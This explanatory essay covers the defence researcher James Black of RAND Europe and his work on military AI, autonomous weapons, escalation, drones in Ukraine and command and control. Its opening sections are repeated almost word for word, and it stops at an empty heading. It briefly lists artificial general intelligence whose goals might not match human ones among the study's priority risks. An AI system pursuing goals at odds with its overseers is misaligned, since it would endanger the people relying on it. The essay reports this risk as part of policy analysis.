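# James Black of RAND Europe on military AI, autonomous weapons and space

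## James Black's research and the 2024 study of military AI

James Black is a defence researcher at RAND Europe, the European arm of the non-profit policy research institute RAND. Researchers at RAND developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s and 1960s. Black studies how states compete, deter one another and fight, and how new technologies, chiefly AI and satellites, change that. Before joining RAND he worked in the UK Parliament and in the defence programme of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. He has held a non-resident NATO 2030 fellowship. He was an assistant director at RAND Europe until 2025, and RAND's *Research Staff* page now lists him as deputy director for defence and security and European lead for space.

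Black's clients are mostly governments. According to a biography from SmallSat Europe, a space industry event, they include defence ministries, foreign ministries and space agencies across NATO, as well as Australia, Japan, Ukraine and the institutions of the EU and NATO. Some of this work is classified. Between 2023 and 2025 he gave evidence at five UK parliamentary committee hearings, including hearings for the Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), the Commons Defence Committee's inquiry into defence AI and a Lords inquiry into the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

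In March 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) and Foreign Office commissioned a study from RAND, which Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) published that September as *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. The departments wanted to know what risks and opportunities military AI might create at the level of national strategy, because most earlier research dealt with the battlefield or with civilian AI safety. They did not ask whether Britain should want military AI, and the government's Defence AI Strategy of 2022 had already committed the armed forces to adopting it.

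Officials from both departments helped to refine the study's framework and reviewed the draft. RAND's reviewers also checked it, and the government published the study on its website as an "independent report". RAND states that its publications need not reflect its clients' opinions. The team told its client some unwelcome things, for example that British spending on military AI lagged well behind the political rhetoric. The client's influence shows more in the framing. The analysis centres on "strategic advantage", a central idea in the government's 2021 review of security and foreign policy, and the first recommendation is to adopt AI faster.

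### What kind of thing AI is

Black and his co-authors adopt the MOD's definition of AI as a family of general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies used across the economy and in war. In *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, Black (2025) compares AI to the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. Because AI has so many civilian uses, private firms lead the innovation and sell to civilian customers, so a defence ministry is a minor buyer with little power over the market. Software also crosses borders easily, while most existing controls on dangerous technology cover hardware such as missiles, engines and nuclear material. Black notes that AI, unlike an engine, takes over some of the thinking, so it may become "an actor in warfighting" as well as a tool.

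AI is also a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, rules and incentives around it. People choose the training data, write the prompts and decide when to trust the output. A ministry can buy an excellent model and gain little from it if its data sit in incompatible databases or its experts lack security clearance. Black and colleagues give the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project that Google worked on until its employees objected. Black told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the "socio" half was harder. Governments have to agree on rules across borders and work with industry more closely than ordinary procurement allows, and do both quickly enough to keep up with the technology.

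Planners normally calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its impact. An insurer can do this for floods using a century of river levels, but there is no comparable record of wars between AI-equipped armies. Under such deep uncertainty, where both numbers are guesses, Black and colleagues prefer methods that look for the plan with the least regret across many plausible futures. Black asked the Lords for regulation built on the same principle. This seems right to me as a response to ignorance, but a study that attaches no likelihoods to its scenarios is very hard to prove wrong.

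## James Black's research and the 2024 study of military AI

James Black is a defence researcher at RAND Europe, the European arm of RAND. RAND is a non-profit policy research institute whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s and 1960s. Black studies how states compete, deter one another and fight, and how new technologies, chiefly AI and satellites, change the way they do so. Before joining RAND, he worked in the UK Parliament and in the defence programme of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. He has held a non-resident NATO 2030 fellowship. He was an assistant director at RAND Europe until 2025, and RAND's *Research Staff* page now lists him as deputy director for defence and security and European lead for space.

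Black's clients are mostly governments. A biography from SmallSat Europe, a space industry event, lists defence ministries, foreign ministries and space agencies across NATO, as well as Australia, Japan, Ukraine and EU and NATO institutions. Some of the work is classified. Between 2023 and 2025 he gave evidence at five UK parliamentary committee hearings, including hearings for the Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), the Commons Defence Committee's inquiry into defence AI and a Lords inquiry into the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

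In March 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) and Foreign Office commissioned the study that became Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. The departments wanted to know what risks and opportunities military AI might create at the level of national strategy, because most earlier research dealt with the battlefield or with civilian AI safety. The government's Defence AI Strategy of 2022 had already committed the armed forces to adopting military AI, and the departments did not ask whether Britain should want it.

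Officials from both departments helped to refine the study's framework and reviewed the draft. RAND's reviewers also checked it. RAND states that its publications need not reflect its clients' opinions, and the government published the study on its website as an "independent report". The team told its client some unwelcome things, for example that funding for military AI lagged behind the political rhetoric. The client's influence shows more in the framing. The analysis focuses on "strategic advantage", an idea central to the government's 2021 review of security and foreign policy, and the first recommendation is to adopt AI faster.

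### What kind of thing AI is

Black and his co-authors adopt the MOD's definition of AI as a family of general-purpose technologies, which are used across the whole economy and in war. Black (2025), in *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, compares AI to the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. Because AI is general-purpose, private firms lead the innovation and sell mainly to civilian customers, so a defence ministry has little power over the market. Software also crosses borders easily, while most existing controls on dangerous technology deal with hardware such as missiles, engines and nuclear material. Black notes that AI, unlike an engine, takes over some of the thinking, so it may become "an actor in warfighting" as well as a tool.

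AI is also a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, rules and incentives around it. People choose the training data, write the prompts and decide when to trust the output. A ministry can buy an excellent model and gain little from it if its data sit in incompatible databases or its experts lack security clearance. Black and colleagues give the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project that provoked a backlash inside Google, which was working on it. Black told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the "socio" half was harder. Governments have to find the political will to agree on international rules and work more closely with industry than they are used to, and do both fast enough to keep up with the technology.

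Planners normally calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its impact. An insurer can do this for floods using a century of river levels, but there is no comparable record of wars between AI-equipped armies. Under such deep uncertainty, where both probability and impact are guesses, Black and colleagues prefer methods that look for the plan with the least regret across many plausible futures. Black asked the Lords for regulation built on the same principle. This is a sensible response to ignorance, but a study that attaches no likelihoods to its scenarios is very hard to prove wrong.

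### How the 2024 study works

In four weeks, the team reviewed about 200 publications, chosen from a longlist of 1,500, and interviewed 54 people from government, NATO, the UN, universities, think tanks and industry, including staff of Palantir, BAE Systems and Google DeepMind. It also drew on seven workshops and two of the parliamentary inquiries. Black, the study's lead author, spoke at two of those workshops and was a witness at both inquiries, so some of the evidence came from him. The team ran no experiments or new war games. The study is best read as a summary of what experts believed in the spring of 2024, and Black and his colleagues call its framework tentative.

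The map starts with the single state. A state's *potential* for advantage lies in its society, economy, defence industry and forces. Its *propensity* for advantage is its skill at using those resources to get results, by making strategy, coordinating departments and sending clear signals to rivals. AI can change both. Britain's potential, for instance, includes strong AI researchers, but the country is weaker in computing infrastructure, energy costs and finance for growing firms. Its propensity depends partly on whether the MOD can use the talent Britain has.

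The framework next covers the international system, where AI may change who the important actors are (such as large AI firms), what rules bind them and how they deal with each other. Its last two parts sort these effects by situation, from peacetime alliances through crises to nuclear war and reconstruction, and by type of actor: superpowers, middle powers and small states, democracies and dictatorships, firms and armed groups.

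The sorting is useful because the same application often belongs in two categories. In NATO, for example, language models could translate between officers from 32 countries, and shared software could give them the same picture of the battlefield. But the richer members will adopt such systems first, and some may refuse to share them. The allies' forces could then be less able to fight together than before.

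Out of all this the team picked ten priorities:

| Part of the framework | Priority issues |
|---|---|
| National | Economic disruption and economic warfare; manipulation of information, such as deepfakes; changes in the productivity, mass and lethality of armed forces |
| International, by type of actor | Erosion of the rules-based order; AI-enabled repression and its export; stronger non-state actors |
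| International, by type of conflict | The balance between offence and defence; escalation; nuclear deterrence |
| Long-term trend | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the chance that its goals would not match human ones |

An issue qualified if experts thought it could do significant or severe harm to national interests in the short to medium term. It also qualified if it could lead to catastrophe later and needed action now because a global response takes a long time to build. "Significant" meant a disadvantage in hostile acts short of war, and "severe" meant a disadvantage in conventional war. The team singled out information manipulation, stronger non-state actors, AGI, and the linked issues of offence and defence, escalation and nuclear deterrence as potentially the most serious.

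Black and colleagues begin by complaining that the debate fixates on killer robots and existential threats at the expense of duller subjects such as logistics and personnel systems. Their own list of ten has no separate entry for killer robots, yet bioweapons, nuclear war and AGI are all near the top. This is partly because they ranked the entries by size of harm and left out likelihood, which will always favour catastrophes. On bioweapons, they even noted early evidence that fears about the language models of the day were overstated.

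### From faster decisions to a first strike

To test the study's reasoning, suppose a state uses AI to sort intelligence and propose targets, so that its commanders decide much faster than before. Its rival can tell that something has changed but not how much, because the level of automation depends on software that can't be seen from outside. A software update could also change that level overnight.

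When a crisis begins, the rival's leaders do not know whether they have hours or minutes to deliberate. They fear that a fast, accurate strike could destroy their headquarters and weapons before they can respond. This "use it or lose it" thinking leads them to consider attacking first, or at least putting their forces on a footing that alarms the other side. Black and colleagues stress that this can happen even if AI has not given the attacker an edge, as long as one government believes it has.

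The same fear can affect decisions about nuclear weapons even when the launch system contains no AI. If a rival's AI became good at finding submarines, a government that relies on hidden submarines for retaliation might doubt they would survive and feel pressure to act early.

Each step is plausible, but the last is the weakest. Frightened leaders can also disperse their forces, wait or call the other side, and the study offers no historical case of AI leading a government to do otherwise. Its evidence comes from earlier literature, interviews and war games.

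Black had set out much of this a year earlier, at the Lords hearing of April 2023, which dealt mainly with autonomous weapons. Asked whether AI would make conflicts escalate faster, he replied that speed was only part of the problem, and that a system's safeguards and knowledge of the adversary also matter. AI might help analysts work out how a foreign government thinks, but it also makes that task harder, because each side must now consider how machines will shape the other's reading of a signal. In Black's view, deterrence theory gives limited help because Cold War scholars developed it for two blocs led by humans, while today there are several major powers and machines play a part in their decisions.

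Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then at the technology company Fujitsu, gave the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee a comparison between military AI and financial trading. Automated systems trade in about four thousandths of a second. Markets guard against runaway errors with "speed bumps", short delays that other machines supervise. Dear expected armies to use AI to check AI in a similar way, and thought the number of military "flash crashes" would stay roughly the same.

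Dear himself raised the problem with this comparison. A one-millisecond delay reportedly costs a trader hundreds of millions of dollars a year against a competitor without one. Regulators solve this by imposing the delay on everybody. War has no regulator, so a side that installs a speed bump has to hope that the enemy has done the same. The rate of accidents therefore seems unlikely to stay flat.

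Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, was more worried. The committee's chair had suggested that good intelligence about a rival's AI might restrain escalation. Payne agreed that it could, but described a RAND war game in which a conflict between two teams of humans and machines escalated quickly. Neither side knew how much the other had handed over to automatic decision-makers, so players felt they had to strike first.

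Payne did not name the game. It was probably the one in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. That team did find inadvertent escalation, but in their summary they attribute it to the speed of the autonomous systems and don't mention players acting too soon out of uncertainty. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. The researchers concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

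So the game supports Payne's conclusion better than his explanation, and it is slightly at odds with Black's point that speed is not the only factor. It was also one exploratory exercise, and later games have not settled the matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players into a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and concluded that we don't know what causes AI escalation.

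### What the study recommends

The right policy depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If uncertainty drives escalation, governments can reduce that uncertainty by sharing more information with each other. Sharing information will not help much if the cause is the speed of the machines, which would then have to be slowed down.

Black and colleagues mostly propose remedies for uncertainty, such as lines of communication between rival militaries, published doctrine and common reporting of incidents. They also suggest that states could signal how much autonomy their uncrewed systems have during a crisis, and avoid jamming a rival's systems so that those systems can still reach a human operator. A few proposals would also deal with speed. Governments could declare a moratorium on AI in nuclear command systems, or the nuclear powers could agree to keep a human in every decision to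 use a nuclear weapon.

These measures belong to the largest of three groups of recommendations, which covers shaping international rules. Here the team advises starting with small, non-binding agreements and consolidating them into firmer ones over time. It warns that this could take decades or require a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first test ban treaty in 1963, a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

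Another recommendation is to speed up adoption at home while making society more resilient to hostile or faulty AI. The remaining one is to make developing military AI slower and costlier for adversaries. Export controls on chips are the familiar way to do this, but the team also mentions monitoring energy use to find hidden computing sites, corrupting a rival's training data, and undermining an enemy commander's trust in the AI's output.

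These aims conflict. A government that secretly corrupts its rival's training data gives that rival good reason to distrust any promise of openness. It may also make the rival's weapons less predictable, which the confidence-building measures are supposed to prevent. Black and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, calling the balance between competing and cooperating "a delicate dance", but they do not say which aim should take priority when the two conflict, and this is the study's most important gap for a government in a crisis.

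### The 2026 chapter

Black returned to the subject as sole author of a book chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). Its abstract repeats the 2024 study's premises that AI is a family of general-purpose technologies and that organisation, culture and doctrine will decide its military effects as much as engineering will. Black argues more pointedly that greater lethality, a shifting balance between offence and defence, faster proliferation and stronger non-state groups could together make the world less stable if governments manage them badly.

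In 2024 the team had left open whether AI favours attack or defence. Drones and AI-guided fires might help an attacker to move and break through. They might equally make it so hard to hide and gather troops that fighting becomes a slow war of attrition. Each new weapon also soon meets a countermeasure. The abstract leaves the question open too, as Black writes that AI "could" alter the balance.

Black lists access to talent, data and computing power as sources of national strength, along with the quality of government and regulation. Similar points appear in the 2024 study, where AGI was one contentious entry in a list of ten. Black now gives AGI more prominence, describing an escalating race for it that threatens international peace. He recommends combining hard and soft power by adopting AI responsibly while working to lower the risks of competition.

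Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have taken the idea of a race much further, suggesting that a rival close to superintelligence could create an opening for a disarming preventive strike, and that great powers need a strategy of "mutually assured AI malfunction" to stay safe. This is the same "use it or lose it" argument, except that the government fears what a laboratory may soon build. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites their argument as an example of the hype around military AI.

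Whether the fear makes sense depends on how long a lead in AI would last. In 2024, Black and colleagues doubted that such a lead would last long. The first country to field a new technology is often not the one that gains most from it, and Russian and Ukrainian forces have quickly copied each other's tactics with commercial drones. The team thought that secret systems built for the military might be an exception, because rivals cannot easily see what to copy. If AGI turned out to be that kind of system, there would be a stronger case both for striking early and for agreeing on limits beforehand.

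## Autonomous weapons, drones and human control

Autonomous weapon systems can select and engage targets with little or no human intervention. The House of Lords set up its Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in January 2023 to examine them. On 20 April the committee questioned Black, Keith Dear and Kenneth Payne, together with Courtney Bowman of Palantir, an American company whose software helps armed forces find targets. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that the discussion of human control began with a question from Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces.

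British commanders pass authority to use lethal force down a chain that runs from ministers to the battlefield, and they expect each person in it to use judgement. Houghton pointed out that nobody can delegate judgement to a machine in this sense. An officer who switches on an autonomous weapon authorises it to act and keeps legal responsibility. Houghton asked what risks that officer should weigh first.

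### Black's test for handing over a decision

Black listed several factors to consider: how complex the task is, in what surroundings the machine will do it, and what follows if it succeeds or fails. He also included how well a person would do the same job, given that people get tired, angry and traumatised, and sometimes commit war crimes, and whether some other capability could achieve a similar effect. He did not weight these factors and explained them mostly through examples.

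Black's example of a machine that already "decides" to kill is the landmine, which explodes when something treads on it. It can't move or choose between targets, and Black said that, within the existing legal limits, people are broadly content with it in some situations. It is an odd example to reassure people with, because Britain and most other countries have banned anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa treaty. These mines can't distinguish a soldier from a child and may keep working for years after a war, so a machine with almost no freedom can still kill indiscriminately if it stays active long enough. Black did not mention time, but the committee later included it among the factors that determine human control.

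Both Black and Payne used the example of a ship under missile attack. Payne named Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire at incoming missiles on its own, and saw no room for meaningful human control over such a fast decision. Black had already noted that the setting is fairly uncluttered, so a machine has few chances to mistake a civilian for a threat. He also said that if the crew does not use the weapon, the missile hits the ship, and that the only other way to protect the ship is not to send it there.

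Black contrasted the ship with a weapon that scans people's faces in a crowded megacity to identify threats. The task is much vaguer, civilians are everywhere, and earlier AI systems have shown racial and gender biases. He did not rule out such a weapon, though, and said the choice came down to "a question of risk appetite".

Payne's example is nuclear launch. An intercontinental missile takes about 20 minutes to arrive, which leaves a person some time to decide, and the consequences are vast. Black placed this at the far end of a scale that starts with the landmine, and said the difficulty was finding the grey areas in between.

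The test works well enough for these four cases but is less useful when the factors conflict. Suppose enemy jamming cuts the link to an armed drone over a town where soldiers are under fire. The soldiers may have no other help, which favours letting the drone choose its own target, but there are civilians in the street, which counts against it. Black's list does not settle which consideration should take priority. Whether alternatives exist also depends on what a government bought years earlier, since a force with no other defence will always find autonomy necessary. Black partly addressed this by saying that states should invest in other means where the ethical risks are high.

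### Error rates, value judgements and the "long retreat"

To settle the matter, Dear proposed putting people in a simulator, counting how often they attack the wrong target or miss the right one, and giving the machine the same test. If the machine made fewer errors of both kinds, he thought it would be unethical not to delegate to it. He imagined a bereaved parent suing the MOD for keeping a less accurate human in charge. In his view, no new legal framework was needed, because officers already train their subordinates, set limits for them and investigate when something goes wrong.

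Payne gave two reasons to doubt this. First, there is no human equivalent of a swarm of 10,000 drones, so some of the most worrying weapons can't be compared with human performance. Second, the laws of war combine two moral ideas that philosophers have never reconciled: that everybody has a right to life, and that commanders may sometimes weigh numbers of deaths against each other. He saw no straightforward way to program that tension into a machine.

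Bowman said machines can count, measure and recommend, but value judgements, such as whether an attack is proportionate, belong to "moral human agents". Legal experts and software engineers at another of the committee's sessions went further and, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*, said AI would probably never be able to judge proportionality. That was a bold prediction to make about software in 2023, but the objection to Dear doesn't depend on it. Dear's method uses error rates, which require a correct answer to count errors against. A simulator can check whether a system has correctly identified a tank, but whether destroying that tank justifies killing the family next door is a different kind of question, with no such answer to check against. Dear's method therefore suits identification much better than the decision to attack.

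Palantir sells software that suggests targets and leaves the decision to a person, so Bowman's position also fits her employer's products. That position is reassuring only if the person really decides, and Payne warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough thought. To counter this, Bowman proposed training operators and showing them the system's confidence level, so they know when to step in.

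Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must keep real influence over a weapon's use of force. Payne called it "the last trench-line" in a long retreat. Armed forces first promised a human "in the loop", who approves each attack, and then one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. He thought technology had driven them from each position to the next. He dated the phrase to the previous year and a half, but Article 36, a British campaign group, had promoted it since 2013 as a demand on governments. His claim that technology is eroding human control is more persuasive, because nobody can approve each action of each drone in a large swarm.

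Black's summary was that "the biggest risk is our lack of understanding of risk". Armed forces promote officers for flying aircraft, commanding ships and leading people, then ask them to decide how far to trust an algorithm. A commander who misjudges what a system can do will also misjudge every item on Black's list. In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, Burt, writing for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, worried that operators may not clearly understand such complex and opaque technology, and saw this as a reason for concern about any autonomy in weapons. Black concluded that leaders at every rank need to learn more about AI.

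He took the argument further in his article on ethics in the RAF's *Air & Space Power 2025* (2025), calling the debate over humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop simplistic. In Ukraine, he wrote, several AI tools and several people contribute at different stages, from spotting a target to striking it. He would ask who designed and tested the whole arrangement, and who answers for it when it fails, even if that person never pulled a trigger. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar arrangement and proposes that the law treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

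Black also argued that air forces should not wait for perfectly explainable AI, since they already train, test and send to war hundreds of thousands of human minds, which are also "black boxes". The comparison is partly fair, but Payne had identified a weakness in it two years earlier. Officers can delegate to junior soldiers because the army has taught both to think in roughly the same way. A court can also punish a soldier. A fault in shared software could appear on the same day in every aircraft that runs it, whereas one pilot's bad judgement affects one aircraft.

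### Rivals with lower standards

Black pointed out that a government may set acceptable limits on its autonomous weapons in peacetime, then drop them when it feels threatened or when the regime changes. That possibility gives its rivals a reason to loosen their own rules first, in what Black called a "race to the bottom".

Black advised Britain not to join that race. If an adversary uses AI in a way that Britain finds unethical, he argued, Britain should find a different way to defeat it. For example, he said that a country that decided not to use swarms would need to invest heavily in defences against them, so that others gained no advantage.

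Such defences now exist, at least against smaller numbers of drones. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) includes a photograph of an interceptor from Merops, an AI-powered anti-drone system, at a NATO live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025. But a defence against hundreds of drones at once would probably have to choose its targets faster than a person could. A state that gives up swarms may therefore still need to delegate decisions to machines, but it would do so in defence, where Black's ship case makes autonomy easier to justify.

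In the 2025 article he called the choice between ethics and advantage "a false dichotomy". He argued that testing, reliability and clear responsibility help commanders trust their equipment enough to use it fully, and help allies work together. He added that democracies have a responsibility to adopt AI quickly, so that less scrupulous states do not set the norms. Ethics and advantage do go together in much of what the MOD's ethical principles require, since nobody wants a weapon that fails or that an enemy can hack. The argument is weaker in hard cases such as the swarm example, where Britain might have to give up something useful and pay for a substitute.

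The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review observed that Britain's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards. A critic in The Conversation's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025) accepted that this might be true, but denied that it could justify lower standards at home. Black would agree. They disagree more about pace, because he treats speed as part of acting responsibly, while the critic worried about technology developing faster than the rules.

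### Armed groups, exports and arms control

Asked about non-state actors, Black first mentioned technology companies, then violent groups such as Islamic State, which had already used commercial drones for scouting and as crude bombs. Export controls do little to stop software from reaching such groups. They are also harder to deter, because a loose network has no single leadership to threaten. Black thought governments could restrict these groups' dealings with companies and sympathetic states, but would have to accept some of the risk.

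Dear was calmer and dismissed *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film about small killer drones, as propaganda. He said that jamming, or even chicken wire or a net, would probably stop the drones in it. The war in Ukraine has supported his point about nets more than his point about jamming. In 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, Ukrainian forces were hanging nets along highways to protect them from Russian drones. Some of those drones were connected to their operators by fibre-optic cable, which makes radio jamming useless against them.

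He also described a problem with legal arms exports. Governments are willing to sell advanced weapons abroad partly because they know the buyer's crews will not operate them as well as their own crews would. A fully autonomous weapon would not need a skilled crew, so the seller would lose that safety margin.

Black wanted regulation that would hold up across many possible futures, but he gave no example. One possibility is a rule that every autonomous weapon must shut down after a fixed time, because it would help whether the AI turned out to be excellent or poor. A ban on a named technique, by contrast, could be out of date within a year.

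Payne doubted that arms control would work at all. States can't agree on what counts as AI, and armies use it for everything from targeting to administering pensions. Making nuclear weapons requires enrichment plants, which inspectors can look for, but AI needs only computers and scientists. Any state that thought AI gave it a large military advantage would have a strong incentive to cheat. These are serious objections to a treaty on military AI in general, but they are weaker against a rule about use, such as a ban on machines that select people as targets. Cheating would still be hard to prove, but governments could agree on what they had forbidden.

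Drone Wars UK's *The arms race towards autonomous weapons* accused the four witnesses of a pro-industry outlook and of fatalism about stopping AI. The criticism fits some of the evidence, since Dear and Payne both dismissed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI research, and Bowman was unsure that regulation was necessary. But it is unfair to Black, who had asked for a more demanding kind of regulation than exists now. Drone Wars UK did credit the witnesses with suggesting ways to reduce the danger of an arms race.

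### The Lords report, the government's reply and the UN

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023, after hearing 35 witnesses. Members found it difficult to say whether autonomous weapons would do more good than harm. They concluded that the MOD's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality" (quoted in Drone Wars UK, *Proceed with caution*, 2023). They wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, a swift international agreement prohibiting weapons that could not comply with the laws of war, and a ban on AI in nuclear command systems.

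They also asked the government to adopt two definitions. A "fully" autonomous weapon, once activated, would identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A "partially" autonomous one would have some degree of decision-making in those functions.

Ministers refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, giving two main reasons in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, published in February 2024. First, they said campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which "represents a threat to UK Defence interests". Second, they objected that the committee's wording would also cover systems that could act alone in principle but that commanders prevented from doing so in practice. The second reason is a fair criticism of the wording, but the first is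 about negotiating tactics, and refusing on that basis leaves Parliament without a clear way to check which weapons the government's promises cover.

The two sides were closer on human control. The government accepted that accountability can't pass to a machine and promised meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". It said an engagement at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment, the same contrast Black had drawn. It also promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", wording that still allows AI to analyse warnings or advise leaders.

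Drone Wars UK, in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), called the reply a public relations document that described what the MOD already meant to do. That is harsh but largely accurate on the disputed points, though the government did agree to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel. It also promised detailed rules for putting its ethical principles into practice, which the MOD issued that November. Houghton complained instead, in the *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (Hansard, 2024), that the committee had probably felt itself up against a prevailing negativity about autonomous weapons.

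British policy since then has focused more on acquiring the weapons. In 2025 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, promised to double investment in autonomous systems to £4 billion over the parliament, and the RAF brought into service StormShroud, a drone that jams enemy radars to protect crewed aircraft.

The government prefers to negotiate in a UN group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The committee had found that a year of talks there produced no substantive results. In late 2023 Britain joined other states in giving the group a stronger mandate, to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2025, ahead of a review conference in 2026. The mandate left open what kind of instrument this would be, so states could fulfil it without agreeing a treaty.

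### Drones in Ukraine

Black returned to the Lords in March 2024 to give evidence on the war in Ukraine, alongside Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations. Franke had argued for years against the idea of a drone revolution but was starting to change her mind. Black placed himself more on the "evolutionary" side in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), saying that artillery and other traditional weapons still did most of the damage. Franke added that Ukrainians often used drones because they were short of anti-tank missiles and ammunition.

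On land, this now looks too cautious. The Institute for the Study of War reported that by mid-2025 Russian drones could stop Ukrainian forces from using a supply road without any Russian troops occupying it. Armies normally need aircraft or long-range missiles to do that. Black avoided the word "revolution", but his colleagues in the United States have since adopted it. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes a new style of warfare based on large numbers of cheap, expendable machines.

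The fibre-optic drones are also relevant to the test for delegation. In 2025 Black said that lost communications are one situation in which greater autonomy can seem militarily necessary. A cable can also solve that problem, while keeping a person in control. It limits a drone's range and can snag or break, so it will not always work, but it is the kind of alternative he had told the Lords to look for.

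Black rightly called the sea one of the areas where drones had been "most strategically decisive", because they had stopped Russia from blockading Ukraine's grain exports or landing troops near Odesa. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried puts Russian losses at around 20 vessels and credits Ukraine with pushing the Russian navy out of the western Black Sea. Black thought higher levels of autonomy might be possible at sea too, since warships are fairly easy to tell from civilian vessels.

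Long-range strikes have changed more since 2024, when Black thought Ukraine's attacks inside Russia caused some industrial disruption but were largely political and symbolic. The Kyiv Independent reported that in May 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a refinery and set fire to an oil loading station in the heavily defended Moscow region, and the authorities grounded flights at all the capital's airports. Such attacks still have political value, but they also strike fuel supplies.

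Black's main published commentary on drones in 2024 concerns Russian industry. In October 2024 Russia shot down its own S-70, a large stealth drone, after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory. Black, Kennedy and Lucas (2024), in *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine*, used the incident to question Vladimir Putin's plan to make 1.4 million drones that year, a tenfold increase. Russian firms were short of skilled workers and relied on foreign parts and machine tools. Black and his colleagues estimated that the world made 2.4 million drones in 2023, about 70% of them in China, and expected Russia to make up its shortfall by buying Chinese drones.

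They were right about the S-70. Großwald's *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik*, from a defence newsletter, judges that Russia has still not shown it can control the aircraft reliably in contested airspace or build it in quantity. The forecast about numbers was less accurate. Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones the year before. That is his own figure and may include many drones that Russian workers assembled from Chinese parts, but the "cracks" did not stop Russia from fielding drones on a huge scale.

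Black and his co-authors had allowed for this, noting that Russian industry often adapts faster than outsiders expect. They also cited the best example, a factory at Alabuga in Tatarstan that makes a version of Iran's Shahed attack drone. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces the factory to a $1.75 billion deal with Iran and describes how Russia has repeatedly redesigned the drone since.

Russia still depends on foreign technology, and American firms are the main source of the most advanced parts. Bondar (2026) examined 705 components that support AI in Russian systems and found that American firms accounted for about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory hardware. China supplied less than 9% of all components. Governments can control hardware more easily than software, yet these chips reached Russia despite sanctions and export controls.

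## Command and control, and bringing AI into the British armed forces

A drone or missile is of little use until somebody has found a target, decided to attack it and got the order to the right unit. "Command and control" is the armed forces' term for the people, processes and systems that do this.

In a hypothetical operation, a British-led force has to bring supply ships past a coast where the enemy has hidden a truck-mounted anti-ship missile battery. A satellite spots suspicious vehicles, and an army drone confirms what they are. Cyber specialists cut the battery's link to its radar for ten minutes, during which an aircraft destroys the launchers and the ships pass. The timing matters as much as the weapons, because if the cyber attack comes an hour early, the enemy repairs the link and moves the trucks.

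The MOD calls this way of fighting multi-domain integration. Its doctrine recognises five domains: land, sea, air, space, and cyberspace combined with the radio and radar frequencies that forces use and jam. Integration is supposed to go further than "joint" operations, the decades-old practice of two or more services working together, by connecting every domain at every level of command and bringing in allies and civilian departments. *Multi-Domain Integration in Defence* (Black, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Pentagon compares its own version to Uber. The network would match a target with a suitable weapon, much as the app matches a passenger with a driver.

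### Why the team expects current methods to fail

The MOD's in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, asked a group led by RAND Europe for four papers on how command should change by the 2030s. The first, *Command and Control in the Future* by Black, Lucas and colleagues (2024), draws on a literature review and an expert workshop in Stockholm.

Its argument depends on the difference between complicated and complex problems. A complicated problem is hard, but an expert can work out cause and effect in advance. In a complex problem, the parts react to each other, so a small action can have large effects that nobody predicted. War is complex because the enemy adapts.

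Traditional command suits complicated problems. Information goes up a hierarchy, a commander decides, and orders go down. This assumes that the situation will be much the same when the orders arrive. In the convoy example, the enemy may work out why its radar link failed and put out decoy launchers the next day. Black and his co-authors want commanders to treat each action partly as a test, and to decide beforehand what would show that the plan was failing.

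They found no good way to measure complexity, so they could not say whether it is increasing or whether commanders simply face higher expectations than before. Strict hierarchy is also still useful, because a government needs to know that its forces will obey nuclear orders, and clear lines of authority help to stop units from firing on their own side.

### AI from sensor to decision

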